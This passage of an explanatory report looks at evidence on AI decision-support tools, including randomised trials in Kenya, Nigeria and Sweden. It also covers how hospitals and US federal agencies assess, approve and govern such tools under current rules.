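The benefit can shrink further after the alert. Suppose doctors act on half of the eight alerts for patients they would have missed, and earlier treatment prevents serious harm in one of those four. The tool then helps one patient in 1,000, too few for a hospital to notice in its own statistics.

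The easiest way to look for an effect is to compare outcomes before and after a hospital adopts the tool, since the hospital already has the records. But, as in the Polish colonoscopy study, something else may have changed in the same months. Comparing the change with that at similar hospitals without the tool would account for influences they share, such as a mild winter, but not for changes at the one hospital, such as a new head nurse.

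A randomised trial assigns the tool by chance, so other influences should affect both groups about equally. Researchers often randomise clinicians instead of patients, because a clinician who sees advice about one patient may remember it when treating the next. But patients of the same clinician tend to receive similar care, so the trial needs more patients. A trial measures the effect of the software together with the training, staff and setting around it. If it finds no effect, it may not show where the failure occurred.

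### A randomised trial in Kenya

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested AI Consult, the language-model tool described earlier, at 16 Penda Health clinics. The tool checks the record as a clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly gave 52 of them access to the tool, while 51 used the same record system with it switched off.

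The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who did not know the patients' groups phoned them on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians independently judged each reported event.

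Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the tool, but the confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The adjusted estimate corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

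The raw percentages were slightly better for clinicians without the tool, but the adjusted ratio was better for those with it. In coverage for the public, the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw percentages, while Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the adjusted result, a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant.

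The likely explanation is that the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. This kind of imbalance can reverse a result, as an invented example with two clinics shows.

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
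| Clinic with healthier patients | 2 of 200 (1.0%) | 12 of 800 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failures are common. Adjustment corrects for this by comparing patients within clinics. The estimates for 14 of the 16 Kenyan clinics favoured the tool, which fits this explanation. But the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so these are not 14 separate confirmations. The adjusted ratio is the better guide to the tool's effect, but it depends on a statistical model and is still compatible with no effect.

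Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. That is a large effect to expect from any tool, because many patients in primary care have illnesses that clear up by themselves. If half of the 20 failures per 1,000 patients would happen however good the consultation was, and the tool prevented a fifth of the rest, failures would fall to 18 per 1,000. A trial would need about 146,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even without allowing for patients sharing clinicians. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

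The trial's finding that the tool was safe is also uncertain. Reviewers did not attribute any serious adverse event to the tool, and 14 patients in its group died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the other. But the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data cannot rule out that the tool almost doubled the odds of death or hospital admission.

### Better notes, but no clear change in prescribing

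A panel of family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 of the Kenyan consultations. Clinicians with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for completeness. All three differences were statistically significant.

Measures of what clinicians did for particular conditions showed no such improvement. Among patients with a fever, antibiotic use was correct for 42% with the tool and 46% without it. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed with the tool and 5.5% of those assessed without it. Neither difference was significant, but the antibiotic comparison included only 315 patients, so it could have missed a modest improvement. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, which cost 4 cents per patient to run, but the researchers had not planned this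 analysis in advance.

The tool may have improved clinicians' notes more than patients' care. The record system lets clinicians copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so a note can become more complete even if the patient's care doesn't change.

In the review of 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind, the panel rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if every outright rejection was unjustified, clinicians followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of those 716. Because most of the advice was sound, the usual problem was probably that they acted on only part of it. The review covered only cases in which the tool raised an alert, so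 it does not show how many serious errors the tool missed.

An earlier study at 15 of the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, had more encouraging results. It covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, again with half of the clinicians randomly assigned to use AI Consult. Physicians who read a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI Consult group. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients in that group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and more than 60% of patients did not answer.

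The study's figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, yet only about 4% of the patients reached by phone were not feeling better. Some errors may do harm much later, and others may never matter, but the error rate is a poor stand-in for how patients feel a week later. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

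Penda also did more to promote the tool in the earlier study. In the first month, clinicians left about as many serious (red) alerts unresolved as the comparison group would have, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which was not significant. Managers then coached clinicians, told them how they ranked against colleagues and praised those who used the tool well. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the comparison group, and the 13% fall in treatment errors comes from this period. The later trial added no incentives or enforcement.

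The trial began four days after the earlier study ended. In that study, clinicians with the tool gradually learned to avoid errors before it alerted them. If some of them joined the trial's comparison group, they may have kept those habits, which would make the tool look less useful than it was. The earlier study is also weaker evidence because OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded it and took part in the analysis.

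### Reviewers who had seen the patients

People who read only the notes cannot know what the clinician overlooked or left out. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, addressed this problem in a study of 660 patient visits at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading a language model's advice. A physician separately examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without being told which one the model had influenced.

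The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and after 95% of visits they said that the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the advice reduced that share by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The advice reduced the share of plans that lacked a needed drug by 2.5 points, from 38%, but it also led to more tests that the physicians considered useless. The physicians' ratings come from about 450 patients seen after the researchers fixed a fault that had always shown physicians the original plan first.

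Three university physicians who had not met the patients also reviewed the notes for 59 of them. The researchers had chosen cases with a high risk of harm or a large change between the plans, so the sample is useful for comparing the two kinds of reviewer but does not represent the clinics' patients.

| Effect of the model's advice on the same 59 patients' plans | Physicians who read the notes | Physicians who saw the patients |
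|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Plans that risked short-term harm | −12.5 points | −5.0 points |
| Plans that risked long-term harm | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |
| Plans judged less harmful than the alternative | +25.4 points | −7.1 points |

All the effects in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column is. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The university physicians gave the revised plans more credit for treating it. They have more training and may have had a better sense of the long-term danger. The clinic physicians had spoken to the patients, and may have doubted that the extra treatment would work or would help with the problem that had brought the patients in. The study cannot show who was right, because nobody carried out the health workers' plans.

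To check the advice without relying on anyone's opinion, Abaluck and colleagues tested patients with relevant symptoms for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia. After reading the model's advice, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which was a saving. They also dropped one that would have been positive, but this was a health worker's mistake, as the model had advised confirming a positive test before starting treatment. The advice also led them to add 27 anaemia tests. Only one (4%) was positive, compared with 11% when the researchers tested patients more widely, so the model was not directing tests to the patients more likely to have anaemia. The advice did not make treatment for the three conditions more accurate.

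The model made an average of 3.8 suggestions per patient, and health workers followed 34% of them. About 53% of all suggestions, and 58% of those they followed, would have moved the plan closer to the physician's. Health workers followed 37% of the suggestions that would have moved the plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. They did best with general advice to patients and worst with laboratory tests. These percentages are approximate because another language model classified the suggestions, and a suggestion can be good even if the physician did not think of it. They still give little support to the idea that health workers would filter out bad advice.

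Incomplete notes explain part of the problem. When the researchers gave the model the physician's description of the patient, its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that departed from the physician's plan.

### Mammography screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial had a much better result. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to screening in which AI scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

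The first two rows of results come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The other rows come from the final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
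| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers than the usual arrangement, with 44% fewer readings. It recalled 772 women who did not have cancer, compared with 765. Since it found 76 more cancers for seven more false alarms, its net benefit is higher at any plausible value of p, provided that finding those cancers helped the women.

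Finding more cancers at screening may not benefit patients, because some tumours would never have caused illness. The trial's main outcome, interval cancers, helps to test whether it does. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. If the additional cancers found at screening were dangerous and fast-growing, there should be fewer interval cancers.

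There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to treat AI-supported screening as no worse if it could not plausibly raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly met this standard. AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12% overstates the result, which is also compatible with an increase of up to 18%. Fewer interval cancers were large (38 compared with 48) or of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), but the researchers report these differences only descriptively.

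Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Two random groups of almost equal size should have about the same number of tumours, but screening found 76 more in the AI group and only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the difference of 65 may be due to chance. Other cancers would probably have been diagnosed at a later screening, and some might never have been diagnosed. The higher sensitivity does not show that the extra diagnoses help patients, because finding additional harmless tumours also raises sensitivity. It is somewhat reassuring that 53 of the 76 extra cancers found at screening were invasive, mostly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Only longer follow-up could show whether finding them earlier saves lives.

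### What differed between the trials

The Kenyan and Swedish trials both tested AI in routine care, but they differed in more than the technology.

| | AI Consult in Kenya | MASAI in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Check the care of patients with almost any complaint | Find one disease in an image |
| Role of the AI | Gives advice that clinicians may ignore | Decides how many radiologists read an image, and marks suspicious areas |
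| Alternative | One clinical officer without the tool | Two radiologists |
| Main outcome | Treatment failure within 14 days | Interval cancers |
| Standard for success | Fewer failures | No large increase in interval cancers |
| People in the main analysis | 9,347 | 105,915 |

Mammography suits AI because the cancer is in the image and a biopsy can confirm it. A radiologist can look at a marked area, but a clinical officer given a suggestion about a child's fever may have no quick way to check it. The Kenyan tool also depended on what the clinician had typed, so it could not detect a symptom that nobody had recorded.

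In the Swedish workflow, sending an image to a single radiologist eliminated the second reading, and no clinician had to be persuaded by the software's advice for that to happen. In Kenya and Nigeria, every benefit depended on someone choosing the right advice and acting on all of it. The Swedish benefit is available only where mammograms would otherwise be read twice. Wendie Berg, a breast radiologist, told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that replacing the second human reader in Europe is an excellent use of AI. A clinic that already relies on one radiologist per mammogram would have to justify the software by better detection alone.

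The choice of measure also favoured the Swedish trial. It measured cancer detection, which is the software's own task. The AI Consult trial measured treatment failure, which depends partly on the illness and on whether the patient takes the medicine. The Swedish trial would also have counted as a success if AI did about as well as two radiologists with less work. AI Consult had no comparable work to save, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without it.

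MASAI was also larger than the Kenyan trial. With the same number of participants as the Kenyan trial, it would have found about 30 cancers with AI and 23 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The contrast between the trials is therefore weak evidence that image-reading software is better than language models in general. A language-model tool with a narrower task might do better, and a fairer test of such a tool would use a frequent outcome that does not depend on how well the notes are written. For example, a clinic could have a second clinician re-examine a random sample of patients, as in Nigeria, and count how often the first clinician's treatment was right.

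MASAI's result may not carry over to other screening programmes either. The trial tested one AI system in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists, as the breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). In November 2026, England began a larger trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

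## How organisations decide whether to approve a tool

A trial like England's takes years, and most organisations have to decide whether to approve a tool before anyone has run such a trial on it. They usually state what the tool is for, question the supplier, review the evidence and try the tool on a small scale. If they approve it, they name a person who is responsible for it and agree what would make them stop using it.

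### The steps and the documents

A tool's stated use should name the users, the cases and the action that a score will prompt. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 qualitative studies of clinicians and found that clinicians wanted advice they could act on. One emergency doctor said that most colleagues ignored a sepsis score because it had "not proved helpful to what we do next". In another study, a hospital replaced percentages with three visual risk levels soon after launch, and clinicians found these easier to act on.

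The White House budget office, OMB, describes the later steps in memorandum M-25-21, its 2025 rules for AI in federal agencies. It encourages buyers to record a tool's known limitations and to check that the supplier did not train the model on the test data. An agency that cannot inspect a model can still ask it test questions, or give the supplier test cases and examine the results.

An agency must write an impact assessment for tools with serious effects on rights or safety. In it, the agency compares the expected benefits with the existing process, judges whether the data suit the purpose, and describes the possible effects of using the tool and of not using it. The assessment also includes costs and dates for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. An agency can run a small, short pilot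 under lighter rules if its chief AI officer certifies the pilot.

Much of the evidence comes from the supplier's documentation, often a model card, which is a short summary of a model's purpose, test results and known limits. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that such documents specify what to report but not how good a result has to be. A model card also describes the model in general, so the organisation still has to argue that the model is fit for its particular use.

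An organisation can make its case for approving a tool in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Mukundan and colleagues propose a similar approach, the Validity Case, which links one specific claim to its evidence, its assumptions and the uses they permit. The organisation also states in advance what it will do if the argument fails, such as narrowing the use, gathering more evidence or reviewing past decisions. A reviewer can then directly challenge the weakest assumption, which might never appear in a list of completed checks.

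### An assessment from start to finish

The hospital, tool and figures in this example are invented. At a US emergency department, a triage nurse gives each arriving patient a priority, and medium-priority patients may wait for hours. A supplier offers software that reads the nurse's entries and flags patients who are likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours.

The hospital first writes down how it will use the tool. When the tool flags a medium-priority adult, a senior nurse will re-examine that patient within 15 minutes. Staff may not use the tool for children or to lower anyone's priority. The alternative is current practice, in which nurses re-examine waiting patients only if someone raises a concern.

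The supplier's answers are mostly satisfactory. The tool predicts admission to intensive care, which is close to what the nurses need to know, although admission depends partly on free beds. Every input is available at triage. The FDA has cleared the tool as a medical device. Three other hospitals have tested its accuracy, but nobody has studied whether patients do better when nurses use it, so the hospital gives it only temporary approval.

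Before testing the tool, the emergency doctors agree to accept up to 30 re-examinations for each seriously ill patient whom staff would otherwise have overlooked. The hospital then runs the tool silently for 16 weeks on 12,000 medium-priority adults, of whom 120 die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The tool flags 600 patients, including 72 of the 120. Its sensitivity is therefore 60% (95% confidence interval 51% to 69%) and its positive predictive value is 12%.

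Staff had already recognised 40 of those 72 patients by the time the tool flagged them, so the tool would have identified another 32. That is about 19 re-examinations for each additional patient, which is within the limit. At ten minutes per re-examination, five or six flags a day would take a senior nurse just under an hour.

With 600 flags, the doctors' limit requires the tool to find at least 20 patients whom staff had not already recognised. The hospital would therefore have turned it down, however high its AUROC, if staff had already recognised more than 52 of the 72 patients.

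The silent run also shows that the tool treats a missing blood pressure as normal, so the supplier changes it to show "no score" instead. The tool also catches only five of the 14 seriously ill patients who needed an interpreter, compared with 67 of the other 106. With so few cases, its true sensitivity for patients who need an interpreter could be anywhere from 13% to 65%.

Finally, the hospital tests whether a blank screen makes nurses less careful. In a rehearsal, 24 nurses each assess a series of simulated patients, including five seriously ill ones whom the tool misses. Half of the nurses work without the tool and recognise these patients in 45 of 60 assessments. The other half work with it and recognise them in 43 of 60. The difference is small, but the data are compatible with anything from a 19-percentage-point fall in the recognition rate to a 12-point rise. The hospital summarises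 its argument in a short safety case.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Medium-priority adults are at least as safe with the tool as without it |
| Evidence | In the silent run, the tool flagged 32 seriously ill patients whom staff had not recognised. Staff may not use it to lower a patient's priority. The rehearsal found no clear loss of attention to unflagged patients. |
| Weakest assumption | Nurses will go on checking unflagged patients as carefully once they are used to the tool |

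The evidence for the weakest assumption is thin, because the rehearsal lasted a day and habits form over months. The hospital approves the tool for six months, in the daytime only, when enough senior nurses are on duty. The head of emergency nursing is responsible for it and can switch it off without asking anyone. A senior nurse will re-examine every medium-priority patient who needs an interpreter, whatever the tool shows. At the current rate, the hospital would need more than two years to see 100 seriously ill patients in this group, so this safeguard will probably continue after the trial period.

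The hospital will stop using the tool if any of the following happens.

- Staff recognise fewer than half of the seriously ill patients whom the tool misses. In the silent run they recognised 30 of 48, or 63%. About 50 such patients should arrive in six months of daytime use, and if nurses stay as careful as before, the share has only about a 2% chance of falling below half by luck.
- Senior nurses reach fewer than 80% of flagged patients within 15 minutes, because the expected benefit depends on the re-examination.
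- The supplier changes the model before the hospital has tested the new version.

If the head of emergency nursing switches the tool off, the department returns to current practice, which staff still follow every night.

### What organisations do in practice

In a 2025 study in *Health Affairs*, Nong et al. found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had done so for bias. The survey covered more than 2,400 hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Local testing was more common in hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system. Paige Nong, the lead author, told the University of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf" that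 may not suit local patients.

ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a newer government survey, counts hospitals in two ways. The figures below cover hospitals that use predictive AI.

| Share of hospitals that evaluated | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
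| At least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

The *Health Affairs* figures are close to the government survey's 2023 figures for all or most models, so the apparent gap between the two sources probably comes from how they count. In the survey, testing became more thorough in 2024, but few more hospitals began testing. That year, 79% of hospitals reported some evaluation or monitoring after launch.

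These figures may overstate how well hospitals evaluate their tools. Only about half of the hospitals invited in 2024 replied, and one person, typically the chief information officer, answered for each. "Evaluated" can also mean very different things. In a poll of 25 health system executives, 92% said their organisations evaluate outside AI tools before using them, but Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* describes methods ranging from formal test cases to limited pilots.

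In the 2024 government survey, 74% of hospitals said more than one body was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and about a quarter named four. Several reviewers may notice more problems than one would, but a nurse who sees the tool fail at night needs to know which reviewer can switch it off.

Evidence from outside medicine is patchier. The inspector general for US tax administration examined five high-impact AI tools that the tax agency (IRS) uses to help select work for its staff. According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026), two had no documented impact assessment and four had no records of data-quality tests. Staff said they had checked the data and found them fit for use, but users are advised on the web page of the data warehouse that supplies these tools not to use it in place of the original systems for operational decisions. Without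 the missing records, later managers cannot find out what staff checked, though the gaps do not prove that the tools work badly.

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet OMB's requirements for high-impact tools or stop using them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes a mixed response. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every tool that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on its safeguards for 90 deployed tools and retired four others or returned them to an earlier stage. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified some tools as not high-impact, which exempts them from the requirements. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not posted updated lists of their tools.

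### RISED and its pass marks

An organisation that wants to fix its pass marks in advance could start from RISED, the set of tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues. Its name stands for five properties:

- **Reliability:** harmless differences in how staff record the same facts, such as a change of units, should alter fewer than 5% of yes-or-no decisions.
- **Inclusivity:** the AUROC for the worst-served group should be within 0.05 of the AUROC for the best-served one.
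- **Sensitivity:** moving the alert threshold should alter at most 10% of decisions. This is not the usual meaning of the word.
- **Equity:** scores should agree with a separate measure of need.
- **Deployability:** the software should respond within half a second and give consistent explanations.

A model passes one of the main statistical tests only if the whole 95% confidence interval is on the acceptable side of the threshold, and fails only if the whole interval is on the other side. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. Equity is not graded pass or fail because the result depends too much on how need is measured. For one model of patients with diabetes, the correlation between score and need was 0.15 with one measure of need and 0.76 with another that was also an input to the model.

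The researchers trained models on public data and applied the tests to them. The table shows five of the results.

| Data and outcome | AUROC | Decisions altered by recording differences | AUROC gap between groups | Decisions altered by moving the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, patients with diabetes | 0.64 | 0.04%, pass | 0.26, fail | 49%, fail |
| 2024 household survey, heart disease | 0.84 | 1.1%, pass | 0.33, fail | 23%, fail |
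| 2021–23 health examinations, diabetes | 0.96 | 2.7%, pass | 0.08, inconclusive | 10%, inconclusive |
| 2024 telephone survey, heart disease | 0.77 | 3.6%, pass | 0.23, fail | 64%, fail |
| Census data, income | 0.89 | 1.2%, pass | 0.11, fail | 34%, fail |

The telephone survey had just dropped its questions about high blood pressure and cholesterol, two of the best predictors of heart disease. The health examinations included a blood-sugar measurement that almost defines diabetes. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that the quality of the inputs matters more than the number of patients. In the tests on the income data, the model selected people from the least-selected racial group at 12% of the rate for the most-selected group, far below the 80% minimum that US employment regulators use as a rule of thumb.

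The threshold results look worse than they are because the test moves the threshold from 50% to values between 10% and 90%. Suppose one patient in ten has the outcome, and a weak but well-calibrated model gives almost everyone a risk of 5% to 20%. A 50% threshold flags nobody and a 10% threshold flags about half the patients, so switching between them changes about half of all decisions. No hospital would consider both thresholds. In each of the six real health datasets, at most 15% of patients had scores within five percentage points of the starting threshold. Starting at 50% also makes the reliability test easier to pass, because few patients score close enough to 50% for a small recording difference to change the decision. A hospital should therefore run both tests around the thresholds it might use.

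The gap between groups also needs careful interpretation, because small groups can produce extreme values by chance. Leaving out groups of fewer than 30 people reduced the gap in the household survey from 0.33 to 0.22, which is still a clear failure.

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a failed test as a reason to investigate. A developer might find that the training data includes too few members of one group, or that the inputs are too weak to separate high risks from low ones. After any fix, the developer should repeat every test, because a change that helps one group can harm another, as happened with Amsterdam's welfare model. The researchers did not test any product on sale. Passing the tests would only show that a model is ready for a silent run.

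### Advice to commanders and the Pentagon's directive

A commander may need to approve a tool and then withdraw approval the same day. CSET advises commanders to specify when, where and in what context staff may use decision support, and to prepare staff to change its settings as conditions change. For example, a commander could authorise object recognition only in clear weather, given how far Maven's accuracy fell in poor visibility.

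CSET also wants operators to learn a system's limits, and those involved in lethal operations to pass an exam for their role. Units would renew their certification regularly and share performance figures with data scientists and testers. Each unit would have a Responsible AI Officer to record software flaws and user mistakes, much as the military services already record accidents. These records would be more informative if the officer also counted how often staff used the tool.

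CSET's advice is not binding, and Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover decision support. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think this omission rests on the mistaken assumption that software does not impair a person's judgement as long as it only makes recommendations. In their view, a ranked list of targets narrows the decision before the commander sees it, and the speed of the process makes each recommendation hard to check.

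One proposal is for the Pentagon to extend the directive in four ways. A named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement that involves AI-recommended targets. Operators would carefully review each of these targets at every stage. The software would keep readable records of how it reached its output, and lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare".

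The case for closing the gap is strong because a mistaken recommendation can kill people, just as a weapon error can. The second proposal is less convincing by itself, because extra reviews can all miss the same outdated record, as happened at Minab. Requiring reviewers to consult a different source from the one the software used would probably be more effective.

### What the rules require in December 2026

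In 2016, the US Congress exempted some clinical software from regulation as a medical device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. To qualify, the software must work with medical information such as patient records, and it must not analyse medical images or signals. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), it must also support or advise a health professional, and let that person review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying primarily on them.

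The FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions on 6 January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter note that the agency has not defined "clinically appropriate". JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA also dropped automation bias and urgency from its discussion of whether software merely supports a clinician. But the agency still regulates software for urgent decisions as a medical device, which is why the hypothetical triage tool needed clearance.

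The FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size, according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026). Its commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". For exempt software, a hospital's own assessment may be the only independent check before doctors start using it.

The EU's AI Act will impose more duties for high-risk systems, but a July 2026 amendment postponed them. Mukundan and colleagues list requirements on risk management, testing, data quality, bias, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built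 into products that already have their own safety rules. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* puts medical devices in the second group and gives the original dates as August 2026 and August 2027. European buyers therefore cannot yet assume that a supplier has met these requirements, though they can ask for the same evidence in a contract.

The rules for US federal agencies already apply, though the intelligence agencies are exempt. The Office of Management and Budget counts a tool as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes that some tools are high-impact, such as those that assess patients' risks, inform pretrial release or help decide who receives benefits. Agencies must test a high-impact tool, complete an impact assessment, monitor the tool, train its operators, and give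 the people it affects a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. They must safely stop using a tool that does not comply.

Whether a tool counts as high-impact depends largely on whether its output is the "principal basis" for a decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office regards AI that supports the evaluation of applicants as probably outside the high-impact category. That holds only if officials examine each application themselves. An agency could check this by hiding the AI's output from some officials and comparing their decisions with those of the rest.

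### When checklists become paperwork

Critics of approval procedures argue that staff will learn to complete the forms without examining the tool. The federal record gives them some support. NASA said its one high-impact tool had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished. The Department of Homeland Security posted its inventory three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department's border agency stopped classifying an identity tool for travellers as high-impact, gave no reason, and erased the risk-management entries it had made. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned the department against a "box-checking exercise".

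But the same requirements led other agencies to pause or retire tools, and outsiders could spot the erased entries only because the department had to publish an inventory. The pauses and retirements show that an assessment can have consequences when a rule specifies what happens to a tool that fails. Nobody has reported how the retired tools were performing, so these cases don't show whether the procedure made anyone safer.

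An organisation can make it harder for teams to comply only on paper by asking for results instead of assurances. A reviewer can question a result such as "the tool caught five of 14 patients who needed an interpreter", but "the team has considered bias" could be true of any tool. A limit that doctors set before the silent run is harder to adjust to suit the results than one they choose afterwards. A manager can check the whole procedure by asking which tools reviewers have refused, restricted or stopped. If there are none after several years, the reviews are probably a formality.

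### When delay costs lives

The opposite objection is that careful approval leaves people without a tool that could have helped them. In the triage example, the tool flagged two seriously ill patients a week whom staff had missed. Nobody acted on those flags during the 16 weeks of silent running, and some of the patients may have died as a result. OMB requires an assessment of the effects of not using a tool, which includes this kind of harm. An approval committee can easily overlook such harm because no one will blame it for not switching a tool on.

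However, the hospital could not have learned enough to decide much sooner. After four weeks, it would have expected about 150 flags and eight additional patients, when the doctors' limit required five. With a count of eight, the true average could be anywhere from about three to 16, so the tool might still have fallen short. After 16 weeks, the count was 32, with a range of 22 to 45, entirely above the required 20. Further testing would have delayed the benefit without changing the decision.

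The harm from waiting also depends on whether the tool works, which the test is meant to determine. The Toronto kidney model flagged every infant in its silent run, so skipping the run to save time would have helped nobody. A short test that catches such faults is worth the delay in almost any setting. The case for waiting is weaker when a tool has already passed that test and the delay is for a long study, especially if the tool's errors are easy to correct.

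Organisations can also collect evidence while they expand a tool's use. If a hospital group cannot introduce a tool everywhere at once, it can choose at random which sites start first and compare them with those still waiting. The rollout takes no longer than it would have anyway, and the group learns whether patients do better with the tool.

For urgent cases, OMB lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement that would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must justify the waiver in writing, certify every year that it is still valid and report it to OMB. The Department of Homeland Security has gone further by letting its chief AI officer waive any requirement of the department's own AI policy, including its list of prohibited uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer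 must document the reasons and stay within the law and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that such a waiver needs no independent review and never expires. A waiver that lapsed after a few weeks unless the department produced the missing evidence would still allow quick action in an emergency.
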